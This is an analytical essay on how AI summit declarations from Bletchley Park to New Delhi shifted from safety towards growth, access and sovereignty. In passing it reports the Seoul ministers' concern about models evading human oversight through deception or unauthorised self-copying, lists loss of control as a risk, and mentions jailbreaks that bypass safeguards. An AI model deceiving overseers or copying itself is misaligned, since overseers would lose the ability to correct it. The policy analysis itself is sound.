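# How Reframing AI from a Safety Issue to a Sovereignty Issue Changes Which Risks Get Governed

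## What do "safety" and "sovereignty" mean when governments talk about AI?

Governments mostly discuss artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of either safety or sovereignty. AI safety concerns how to prevent serious harm from AI systems, while AI sovereignty concerns whether a state can make its own rules for AI and use it without depending on foreign permission. Sovereignty became much more prominent between 2023 and 2026, most visibly at four international summits in Bletchley Park, England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), written by participants in the New Delhi meeting, describes a shift from "safety" to "action" and then to the spread of AI and its use for development. It lists AI sovereignty among the major themes in New Delhi.

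Whether a government treats AI as a safety issue or a sovereignty issue affects which dangers its officials look for. A ministry that fears losing access to foreign chips will spend its money differently from one that fears an AI system nobody can switch off, and both fears may be well founded.

### Frames

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that defines the problem, identifies its cause and points to a remedy. In the standard account, Entman's *Framing* (1993), to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", that is, more noticeable or memorable. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American news. Journalists treated a civil war abroad as a problem, blamed it on communist rebels, judged the rebels to be atheistic aggressors and presented American support for the other side as the remedy.

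Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When they said the first programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble, but when they said 400 people would die under the same programme, 22 percent did. Entman adds that what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes, because people seldom consider an option that nobody has presented to them.

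He also warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that the frame influenced anyone. People in the experiment chose between two sentences, whereas a finance ministry has more time and more advisers. Finding out whether governments act on a new frame requires evidence about budgets and laws.

### Safety, security and one Chinese word

AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether it comes from accident, misuse or loss of control, and whoever the victims are. If a model that advises on drug doses invents a figure, that is a safety problem even though nobody intended harm. AI security means protecting people, states and AI systems from deliberate attack or misuse. If an intruder tampers with the same model so that it recommends the wrong dose, that is a security problem. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) compares focusing only on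 misuse to worrying about who the pilot is while ignoring the state of the aeroplane.

Specialists draw the line between safety and security differently. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) uses "safety" for preventing unintended harm and "security" for preventing deliberate harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments initiated at Bletchley Park, counts both malfunctions and malicious misuse as safety issues. It reserves "security" for a system's resistance to technical interference, such as a cyberattack or a leak of its code. A terrorist who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen is therefore a security problem under the first definition and a safety problem under the second. Governments at Bletchley used "safety" in a sense closer to the second, broader one.

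The difference has practical consequences. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute renamed itself the AI Security Institute. According to the Center for AI Policy, it limited its work to harms with a clear perpetrator, such as cyberattacks and fraud, and excluded bias and freedom of speech. The Center feared that the institute would also stop working on malfunctions. It has not dropped them entirely, since it helped run the secretariat for a report by Bengio and colleagues that examines both unreliable systems and loss of control.

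Chinese has a single word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out that the word appears in the ordinary terms for national security and cybersecurity, although at the AI summits it clearly meant safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that this ambiguity often makes it unclear which extreme risks Chinese authors mean.

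In Chinese regulation, *anquan* (safety or security) also covers political content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined standards that China's internet regulator issued in March 2025. The standards require developers to guard against 31 "main safety and security risks" and keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Some of the 31 risks match international concerns, but violations of "core socialist values", such as "undermining national unity", are at the top of the list. A delegation that signs a text about *anquan* could therefore have rogue AI systems, hacking or political dissent in mind.

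### Four claims made in the name of sovereignty

Sovereignty generally means supreme authority within a territory, which is the definition *Sovereign remedies* (Ray, 2025) starts from. AI sovereignty is a state's ability to make its own rules for AI and to use AI without needing foreign permission.

A US government order in June 2026 showed what can happen when access to AI depends on permission. On June 12, the government told the American company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that it was disabling both models for every customer. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government feared hostile actors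 could get around the models' safeguards. General access returned at the end of the month. Washington had acted on grounds of national security, but in Britain the order raised concern about the country's over-reliance on American technology, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* (2026).

Governments use the word "sovereignty" for much more than this. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), likens defining the term to nailing jelly to a wall. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of the research, warns that the shared term can hide differences in purpose. The term covers at least four separate claims.

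Sovereignty can mean legal authority over AI within a territory. Stanford HAI notes that France and Brazil are building the institutional capacity to oversee AI in the name of sovereignty. But a law has effect only to the extent that the state can apply it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) separates legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to see what the machines are doing and control them.

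One meaning of sovereignty is **control of infrastructure**, meaning chips, data centres and cloud services. People may call a data centre sovereign because it stands on national soil, because a national firm owns it or because its chips come from a domestic supplier. Few countries could meet the last condition. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the world's AI computing power and China 15 percent. Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* argues that no country can separate itself entirely from the global research, supply chains and data that AI depends on.

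**Sovereignty can mean the ability to build or run models without foreign permission.** A country can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and run it on its own machines. The developer cannot recall the model, so this protects against a repeat of June 2026, but it does not give the country the means to build the next one. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* found that the "sovereign" products sold by Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI increase domestic control in some respects but often change how customers depend on these companies without ending that dependence.

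**Sovereignty can mean protecting language and culture.** The African Union's 2024 strategy, which Ray quotes, warns that AI from outside Africa may undermine national sovereignty and pan-African values. In 2023, Taiwan started a $7.4 million project to develop a model called TAIDE, partly to counter Chinese chatbots, which by law must follow "core socialist" values. Lawfare reports that TAIDE's engineers started from Llama, an open model by the American company Meta, and added Taiwanese government and media data. Taiwan could thus pursue cultural independence while relying on foreign technology.

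Progress on one claim can set back another. For example, Stanford HAI says strict data localization, which requires data to stay in the country, may give regulators more power while hampering research and creating new security weaknesses.

### The risks at stake

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct |
| Misuse | People use AI to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks |
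| Accidents and unreliable systems | AI invents facts, writes faulty code or gives bad advice, though nobody intends harm |
| Violations of rights | Firms or states use AI to spy on people, discriminate against them or silence them |
| Dependence on foreign suppliers | A foreign company or government can withdraw or change a system that a country relies on |
| Unequal access and concentrated power | Some countries go without AI while a few firms and states hold most of the capacity |
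| Costs to workers and the environment | People lose work or pay; data centres use water and energy and cause emissions |

The evidence behind these rows is uneven. Bengio and colleagues found that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in cyberattacks. For loss of control, they relied more on laboratory studies and theory, and they judged from evidence published before December 2025 that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities to cause it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which draws on incident records up to August 2026, also finds that misuse and crime are among the risks that are already more pronounced. Such records are more likely to capture harms that leave a trace, and they don't include cases where a supplier could cut a country off but has not yet done so.

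The 2026 assessment by Bengio and colleagues had more than 100 contributors, but it does not cover everything in the table. They narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that come with the most capable general-purpose models, and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, all of which the 2025 edition had addressed. They do report that access to AI is unequal. In some countries more than half the population uses it, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10 percent.

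Rights received little attention at the New Delhi summit. Amnesty International criticized it for producing no enforceable measures against harmful uses of AI, such as biometric surveillance and predictive policing, according to Open Future's *What Delhi revealed about the challenge of AI sovereignty* (2026).

Reducing one risk can also increase another. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) focuses on domestic computing capacity because it has the largest physical footprint of any part of sovereign AI.

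### When is a risk governed?

Governing a risk can be divided into five steps. Officials name the risk in a text with some authority, researchers study it, someone funds the work, lawmakers or regulators write rules for it, and a public body enforces them. Many AI risks have gone through only some of these steps. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the dangers of their most capable models, but most such efforts remained voluntary and only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn them into legal duties.

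A risk can receive less attention at one step and the same amount or more at another. Privacy lost its place in the 2026 edition of the international assessment, but the European Union's data protection law still binds companies, including some outside Europe. Similarly, summit texts could stop mentioning loss of control in the same year that a government doubles the budget of the laboratory that studies it.

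The steps do not always come in order. Ten days before the June 2026 order, President Trump set up a voluntary scheme for vetting advanced models before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The government then moved to enforcement with little published study to support it, and Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The episode ended with Anthropic promising to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of "jailbreaks", methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. Within a month, the government had moved from a voluntary scheme for managing the risk of misuse to a binding order, and then most of the way back to a voluntary approach.

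### A hospital that runs on a foreign model

Suppose a government hospital uses a foreign company's model to summarize patient records, draft discharge letters and sort arriving patients by urgency. The model runs in a data centre abroad, and a health ministry official has to decide whether to renew the contract.

If she thinks in terms of safety, she asks how often the model gets a summary wrong, who tested it, and on what kinds of patients. Test results are not conclusive, because performance before deployment does not reliably predict performance in real use. She also asks how well the model handles the local language, since current systems do worse in languages that are rare in their training data. Another concern is whether doctors check its output or show automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine without enough scrutiny. She will probably propose better testing, human review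 and a duty to report errors.

When she thinks in terms of sovereignty, she asks where the records are stored and which country's courts can demand them. She also asks what the emergency department would do if a foreign government suspended the model, and whether a second supplier or a domestic model could take over. Her remedies now are local hosting, a fallback system and perhaps a national model. These can conflict with the safety remedies. For example, a domestic model would make the ministry more independent, but patients would be worse off if it made more mistakes.

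Governments can ask a reasonable question about AI and still overlook what happens on the ward. In June 2026, Israel's Health Ministry blocked public AI tools on government hospital computers because it feared cyberattacks and leaks of patient data (Hadar, 2026, *Israel blocks public AI tools on government hospital computers*). Three days later, a follow-up, *Israel blocks hospital AI tools* (Hadar, 2026), reported that physicians and AI experts warned that staff had moved to their personal devices, which created new privacy problems and did little to reduce the cyber risk.

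Neither frame is likely to prompt questions about whether patients know that a model helped decide how long they waited, whether they may refuse, or whether the health ministry could pass their records to the police. Moving the data back into the country protects patients from foreign authorities but may expose them further to their own, and Ray cautions against confusing sovereign AI with individual rights. Somebody should also ask which clerks will lose their jobs, whose water will cool the new national data centre, and whether the hospital needs the model at all or would do better to hire more nurses. Open Future similarly complained that the voluntary commitments companies endorsed in New Delhi take the deployment of AI for granted and leave governments to measure its effects afterwards.

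## How has the wording of the international AI summits changed?

At each of the four summits, governments endorsed a declaration, a short, non-binding text setting out what they agree on. The first and last declarations are among the few documents in which the United States, China and dozens of other countries have jointly stated their concerns about AI, so the wording is a reasonable place to look for a change in how governments frame AI.

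### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the first declaration, and New Zealand joined them a year later, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They saw the main problem as frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, because nobody fully understood what those models could do. They warned that "serious, even catastrophic" harm could come from "intentional misuse" or "unintended issues of control", and worried most about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They also mentioned bias, privacy, fairness and the need to help developing countries build AI capacity, but in much less detail.

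The governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, adopt risk-based policies at home and support an international research network, but added that national approaches might differ. A smaller group, which did not include China, went further on the second day. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and a group of leading AI companies backed testing new models before and after release, with governments taking a growing role.

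The same ten countries and the EU endorsed the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) the following May. The text was for a select group of leaders, so the drop from 29 endorsers to 11 is weak evidence of any change in support for the process. The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals" and mentioned risks only in general terms.

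The next day, ministers issued a more specific statement, backed by 27 countries and the EU. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reprints it in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). India joined this second statement, but China endorsed neither. The ministers described models that might help terrorists and other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that might evade human oversight through deception or by copying themselves without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. Nine months later, the Paris statement contained nothing about thresholds.

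In Paris, governments were mainly concerned that the benefits of AI were unevenly spread. The priorities in the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) were wider access, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, good jobs, sustainability and international coordination. The statement, which covers only civilian AI, uses the word "risks" once, for the danger to "information integrity". Its endorsers praised the work done at Bletchley and Seoul and took note of the voluntary commitments made there, but their new projects had other purposes. Nine countries launched a platform for AI in the public interest, and the summit backed an observatory for AI's energy use and a network to study its effects on jobs.

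The Paris list numbers 58 countries, but Estonia appears twice, so there are 57. The list also includes the United Nations, the European Commission and some bodies that are not public authorities, such as the AI company Hugging Face. China and India endorsed the text, but the United States and Britain did not. Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the Philippines, which had all endorsed the Bletchley text, are also missing. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain objected partly because it thought the statement did too little about national security.

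The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 has the longest list of endorsers. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92, made up of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency. Totals in press reports range from 88 to 91, and Singh and colleagues overcount in one passage by adding the EU and IFAD to 92 countries. The United States and Britain returned to the list, which also includes China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine.

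These governments saw the problem as one of access: many people might never benefit from AI because of poor internet connections, the cost of computing, a shortage of skills and the strain on energy supplies. The words "risk", "harm" and "rights" do not appear in the declaration. Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", the endorsers recognized the importance of security and referred to "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation.

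The verbs also changed. At Bletchley, governments wrote four times that they "resolve" to do something, but in New Delhi they never used the word. The New Delhi text takes note of things six times and uses "voluntary" ten times in fewer than 900 words. One of the documents it notes is the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is meant to widen access to computing power, data and models. Singh and colleagues count only 25 countries and international organizations that endorsed the charter itself.

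### Counting the words

The table shows how often four terms occur in each declaration, with the rate per 1,000 words in brackets. The counts exclude titles and lists of endorsers. "Risks" and "risk-based" count as "risk", but "safeguards", "secure" and "cybersecurity" do not count toward any term. The Seoul figures cover the leaders' declaration without the annex.

| Declaration | Length in words | safe/safety | risk | security | sovereign/sovereignty |
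|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | about 1,135 | 15 (13.2) | 18 (15.9) | 1 (0.9) | 0 |
| Seoul, 2024 | about 680 | 12 (17.6) | 4 (5.9) | 0 | 0 |
| Paris, 2025 | about 790 | 6 (7.6) | 1 (1.3) | 0 | 0 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | about 890 | 0 | 0 | 2 (2.2) | 1 (1.1) |

Singh and colleagues got nearly the same result for safety: 15 references at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi.

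This count misleadingly makes safety look more prominent in Seoul than at Bletchley. Of the twelve uses in Seoul, four are in the names of other things, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and five are in variations on the phrase "safety, innovation and inclusivity". Two of the remaining three concern safety institutes and safety research. The leaders wrote little about what could go wrong, and the fall in uses of "risk" reflects this better than the count of "safety" does.

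The apparent timing of the change depends on which Seoul document is counted. The ministers' statement uses "safe" or "safety" about 25 times and "risk" 22 times, or roughly 13 uses of "risk" per 1,000 words, which is not far below the Bletchley rate. That count suggests that governments were still writing about danger in May 2024 and that the break came between Seoul and Paris. The leaders' declaration suggests that the decline had already begun by Seoul. The ministers' statement is probably the better guide, because it had far more endorsers and is the only one of the two that describes particular dangers.

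The Sunil Abraham Project's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an online reference page, shows a much steeper decline. Its table lists 82 uses of "safe" or "safety" and 57 of "risk" for Bletchley, 38 and 26 for Seoul, 6 and 1 for Paris, and none for New Delhi. The Bletchley and Seoul counts are too high to come from the declarations alone, and the page does not say which documents were counted.

The figures fit if the table combines three documents for each of the first two summits. For Bletchley, these would be the declaration, where "risk" appears 18 times; the statement on safety testing, where it appears 5 times; and the UK government's long account of the discussions, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), where it appears 34 times. The total is exactly 57, and "safe" and "safety" together appear nearly 80 times. For Seoul, the leaders' declaration, its annex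 and the company commitments use "risk" exactly 26 times, and "safe" or "safety" 38 times if one counts titles and "safely".

For Paris and New Delhi, however, the table's figures match the declarations alone, which exaggerates the change. The page reports that references to safety fell by 84 percent between Seoul and Paris, but in the declarations alone they fell by half, from 12 to 6. The last column also mistakenly shows no words beginning with "open" for New Delhi, although the declaration recommends "open-source AI applications".

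Even an accurate word count combines very different uses. The Bletchley declaration uses "security" once, in "food security". The Paris statement uses "safe" or "safety" six times, but two of those uses are in strings of adjectives such as "ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and two more refer to the earlier summits. A count also doesn't show who removed a word, or whether the people who included it intended to act on it.

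The declaration that 92 endorsers backed at the New Delhi summit does not mention risk, although the host government was evidently willing to talk about it. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* reports that Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, told the summit that countries must find "collective solutions for mitigating risks" and put human safety at the heart of AI.

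### The promises beside the declarations

Companies made the most demanding commitments of the summit series. Sixteen firms agreed to them in Seoul, and AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces them in full. Besides the large American developers, the firms included Samsung and Naver from South Korea, two organizations from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China, whose government had endorsed neither Seoul text. More firms joined later, and the Sunil Abraham Project puts the total at 20.

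Each firm promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework would define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how the firm would keep its models below that level and describe what it would do if a model reached or exceeded it. If the firm could not keep the risk below that level, it would not develop or release the model. The weakness is that the firms set their own thresholds. They were supposed to take advice from governments and other "trusted actors", but nobody had the power to reject a threshold that was too lenient.

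These commitments still had an effect in 2025, after the summits had moved on to other subjects. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the frameworks of twelve developers against the same list of criteria, making 780 judgements in all, and notes that lawmakers now use such frameworks as a point of reference. The wording of a declaration is therefore a poor guide to whether an earlier promise still has an effect.

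Singh and colleagues report that thirteen firms made two further promises in New Delhi. The firms agreed to publish anonymized, aggregated data on how people use their AI systems, which should help governments understand the effects on jobs and productivity. They also agreed to improve testing of their models in different languages and cultures, especially those with little representation in AI today. Neither promise deals with severe risks or the conditions under which a firm would stop.

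A heading in Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) nevertheless calls the commitments on multilingual testing and usage statistics "a pair of safety commitments". Testing across languages addresses accidents and unreliable systems, since a model that performs badly in Hausa or Bengali can give a patient dangerous advice. Usage statistics are useful to an economics ministry but do not make any system safer.

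The two sets of promises are also compatible, and joining the second did not release companies from the first. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all made the Seoul commitments, among the New Delhi participants. Host governments did change the subject on which they asked companies for new promises.

The Trusted AI Commons is the clearest case of wording that changed without a matching change in content. Before the New Delhi summit, a working group on "Safe and Trusted AI", which India led with Brazil and Japan, prepared a shared collection of testing tools. Singh and colleagues call it the "AI Safety Commons", a global repository for testing, evaluating and deploying AI systems in the Global South. The summit's declaration calls it the "Trusted AI Commons" and describes it under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI",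 so neither name still includes "safe" or "safety".

The tools remained. CPPR's *India AI Summit* describes the Trusted AI Commons as an open repository of "technical AI safety resources", including benchmarks, auditing instruments and frameworks for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The descriptions are so similar that they very probably refer to one project under two names, although Singh and colleagues do not mention a renaming. The name may well matter to a finance ministry deciding what to fund, though it will hardly matter to an engineer testing a medical chatbot. The endorsers gave the project no money and described it as "voluntary and non-binding".

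### Sovereignty, or growth and access?

Observers agree that safety lost its central place at the summits, but they disagree about what replaced it. There is little evidence in the declarations that sovereignty did. The word appears only once, in New Delhi, where governments said they would work towards a shared understanding of AI "while respecting national sovereignty". This is the old diplomatic sense of the word, that no country may tell another what to do, and it has little to do with owning chips or training a national model.

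The nearest equivalent in Paris is the principle that countries must have "ownership of their transition strategies". The statement links this to the Paris Pact for People and the Planet, an initiative on financing development and climate action, in which "ownership" means that a country receiving support should set its own priorities. Respect for national differences was not new either, as governments at Bletchley had twice allowed for "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

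The declarations fit better with a shift from safety to growth and access. Singh and colleagues describe a move from safety to "impact", and Brookings describes a similar shift. This reading accounts for most of what governments wrote in Paris and New Delhi, including the passages on connectivity, skills, open-source tools and energy. It also fits the promises companies made in New Delhi about how people use AI and whether it works in their language.

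Critics describe much the same movement in harsher terms. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accuses the Paris meeting of "boosterism", and Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) write in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* that the original vision of a safety summit became diluted over time. The choice between "impact" and "boosterism" depends on whether one thinks the earlier agenda served most of the world. Singh and colleagues think it left out questions that matter greatly to developing countries, such as who controls the resources needed to build AI.

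Access to AI was already a side topic at Bletchley in 2023. Governments mentioned the digital divide, and the chair's summary records concerns about market concentration and about countries with limited access to the technology. Britain and its partners also announced an £80 million programme for AI in development, with a focus on Africa. In 2026, access filled nearly the whole declaration, and the dangers of frontier AI were no longer even a side topic.

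The evidence for the sovereignty reading is stronger in what governments said and did around the declarations than in the declarations themselves. Vaishnaw presented India's strategy at the summit as one of democratization, scale and sovereignty, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). India also announced that it would expand its "sovereign" computing capacity, aiming for 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train and run AI models, by the end of 2026. Brookings reports that the United States offered partners American chips, cloud services and models as a way to build their own "sovereign" capabilities.

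Sovereignty also helps explain why the New Delhi text uses the word "voluntary" in almost every section. A government that wants to keep its freedom to decide has good reason to insist that each arrangement be voluntary, while one that only wanted more access to AI would have little. Singh and colleagues note that the United States used the summit to state its strong disagreement with any mechanism for global governance of AI. It still endorsed the declaration, which did not require it to give up anything. This explanation is an inference from the wording, since governments rarely explain in public why they accept a sentence.

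The access and sovereignty readings differ over foreign suppliers. A cheap and reliable American or Chinese model gives access to a country that has none, but it may also leave that country vulnerable, because somebody abroad can withdraw it. The New Delhi declaration is closer to the access reading. Its endorsers wrote about making AI affordable and available, but not about what happens if a supplier cuts a country off. On the sidelines of the summit, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance for secure chip supply chains, Fortune reports. India may have seen this as a way to become stronger through partnership, but it was hardly a move towards independence from foreign technology.

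The change in the declarations is therefore more accurately described as a shift from safety to growth and access, while "sovereignty" describes part of what governments were pursuing outside them. The distinction matters for which risks get governed, because a sovereignty frame should draw attention to dependence on foreign suppliers, just as a safety frame draws attention to loss of control. The New Delhi declaration, which had 92 endorsers, did not mention dependence on foreign suppliers or loss of control.

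## Who wanted the change, and why?

France, India and the United States all wanted the summits to move on from safety, but for different reasons. The French and American governments both called their aim sovereignty, though France hoped to depend less on American technology and the United States hoped to sell more of it.

### France's "third way"

The French position took shape well before the Paris summit. In March 2024 the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, a government-appointed expert body, wrote that an existential threat from AI was "still hypothetical" and could not be the "alpha and omega" of policy. Its members worried more about France falling behind. They calculated that the United States invested 20 times as much in AI as France, or three to four times as much after adjusting for the difference in wealth. They also estimated that AI could raise French GDP by €250 billion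 to €420 billion within ten years.

The commission suspected that safety rules served American interests. *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) gives the example of a US executive order that made American cloud providers tell the government when foreigners used their machines to train powerful models. The commission called this an attempt to slow foreign developers, help economic espionage and reinforce American domination, although the US government had also imposed reporting duties on its own AI companies. Pouget says the commission largely dismissed the dangers of frontier AI as hype. That is a little harsh, since the commission also wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems.

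Anne Bouverot, who had co-chaired the commission, organized the Paris summit as President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy. *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) quotes her explanation for dropping "safety" from the title, which was that a focus on risks tends to "prevent people from being on the front foot". Five days before the summit, she told a committee of the National Assembly that France had a clear economic aim of putting itself and Europe on the world map of AI. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025) records that she wanted a third way, distinct from the American and Chinese approaches, that would rely on smaller open-source models for particular uses.

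By then, French politicians were describing AI as a matter of sovereignty. Presenting a parliamentary report in December 2024, Senator Corinne Narassiguin warned that France must avoid becoming "a mere digital colony" (Euronews, 2024). The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* called for AI systems that "preserve our sovereignty".

Macron's speech on the first day, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), was mostly about investment. He announced €109 billion in private money for AI in France, declared "We are back in the race now," and urged European companies to buy European. Some of the money came from foreign investors, so it would give France more computing capacity without necessarily making it more independent.

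A year later in New Delhi, Macron made independence his main theme. Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026) reports that he offered France and India as proof that countries could resist "hegemony from any quarter", and said that no country should have to be merely a market where foreign companies sell models and download citizens' data. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes his version of sovereignty as an alliance with India as a primary member.

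### India and the fear of missing out

Developing countries objected to who had set the safety agenda and to what it left out. The first objection is only partly fair as a criticism of Bletchley, because India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria all endorsed the declaration there. It is a fairer criticism of the smaller group of ten rich countries that agreed on model testing at Bletchley and endorsed the leaders' declaration in Seoul.

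The second complaint was about access and development. Brookings attributes the change of focus to much of the world wanting to take part in AI and fearing exclusion by cost, regulation or systems that don't fit local needs. Julien Nocetti, an adviser at the French foreign ministry who was speaking for himself, told the National Assembly hearing that workers in poorer countries label the huge data sets from which the dominant companies profit. Yet governments had hardly debated the divide between North and South, he said.

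India presented its summit as a correction to earlier ones. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at its IT ministry, told participants that the summit had been opened to the public to democratize it. Brookings puts attendance at 300,000. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports 600,000 recorded participants, compared with about 100 at Bletchley. Either figure is very large for a diplomatic meeting, but attendance is a poor measure of influence. Alanoca and Okolo report that the organizers kept civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day the heads of large technology companies appeared.

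India also wanted a larger role for itself. In NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute describes India as the country that most confidently rejects the idea that AI is a race between the United States and China. India's plans for sovereignty are fairly modest. Brookings reports that the country is trying to bring AI into its digital public services and its 22 languages rather than build every layer of the technology itself.

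### The American offer

US Vice President JD Vance gave the bluntest speech against the safety agenda in Paris on February 11, 2025. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, but to talk about "AI opportunity" (*JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). He told the leaders present that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

Much of Vance's speech was about protecting American companies from foreign regulators. Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* quotes him as saying that some governments were considering "tightening the screws" on US technology firms, which America "cannot and will not accept". The dangers he did see in AI were censorship, control over what users think, and adversaries getting hold of advanced technology.

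By the New Delhi summit, the US delegation had a more attractive message for other governments. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, the delegation's leader, Kratsios (2026), repeated that "We totally reject global governance of AI" and complained that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance maintained an atmosphere of fear. He then promoted sovereignty to the audience. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) combined the two ideas, describing "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty".

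Kratsios defined real sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology" for the benefit of one's people. He thought complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country, and warned governments against trying it first and joining the market only after they had failed. He said they should adopt the best available chips, data centres and models now, while their own companies developed alternatives. American firms could supply the infrastructure, he said: "They build it; it's yours."

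He supported this with several programmes. A National Champions Initiative would include foreign companies' products in American export packages, the Peace Corps would send technical volunteers, and US development and export agencies would help poorer countries pay. The commercial motive is clear. Kratsios said that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and that more than three quarters of the billion people using the leading American AI platforms were outside the United States.

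Four months later, a US order cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models. A country that relied on those models would have lost access even if it owned the data centre, so a buyer has to own the model as well to have the independence that Kratsios promised.

Alanoca and Okolo had already warned that sovereignty becomes "a marketing opportunity" when governments build critical infrastructure on proprietary systems they cannot audit. They also cite the journalist Karen Hao, who said in New Delhi that companies were gaining control over the meaning of words such as "sovereignty" and "regulation". The criticism is strongest for closed models that customers reach over the internet and weaker for open models on hardware the customer owns, though even those customers will eventually need new chips.

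European companies, like American ones, have something to sell. When Macron told his New Delhi audience that Europe had chosen "sovereign and scaled" AI, his example was the French company Mistral, which he said was worth €12 billion.

### China and Britain

China preferred to discuss AI at the United Nations, where the United States could not decide whom to invite. In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit, President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that called for a governance institution within the UN framework and a greater voice for developing countries. The initiative also opposed technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase Chinese officials commonly use for American sanctions and export controls. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters.

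China had a clear interest in these proposals, which would give it a leading role and help it make allies against American chip controls. It had also endorsed the Bletchley declaration, and RUSI reports that Chinese experts in Paris called for cooperation on reducing AI risks, so its interest in the proposals does not mean that it rejected safety.

Britain, which had started the summit series, moved from safety to security. It refused to endorse the Paris statement partly because it wanted more practical clarity on global governance, whereas the United States rejected global governance altogether. Three days after the summit, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* announced that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name better reflected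 the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications.

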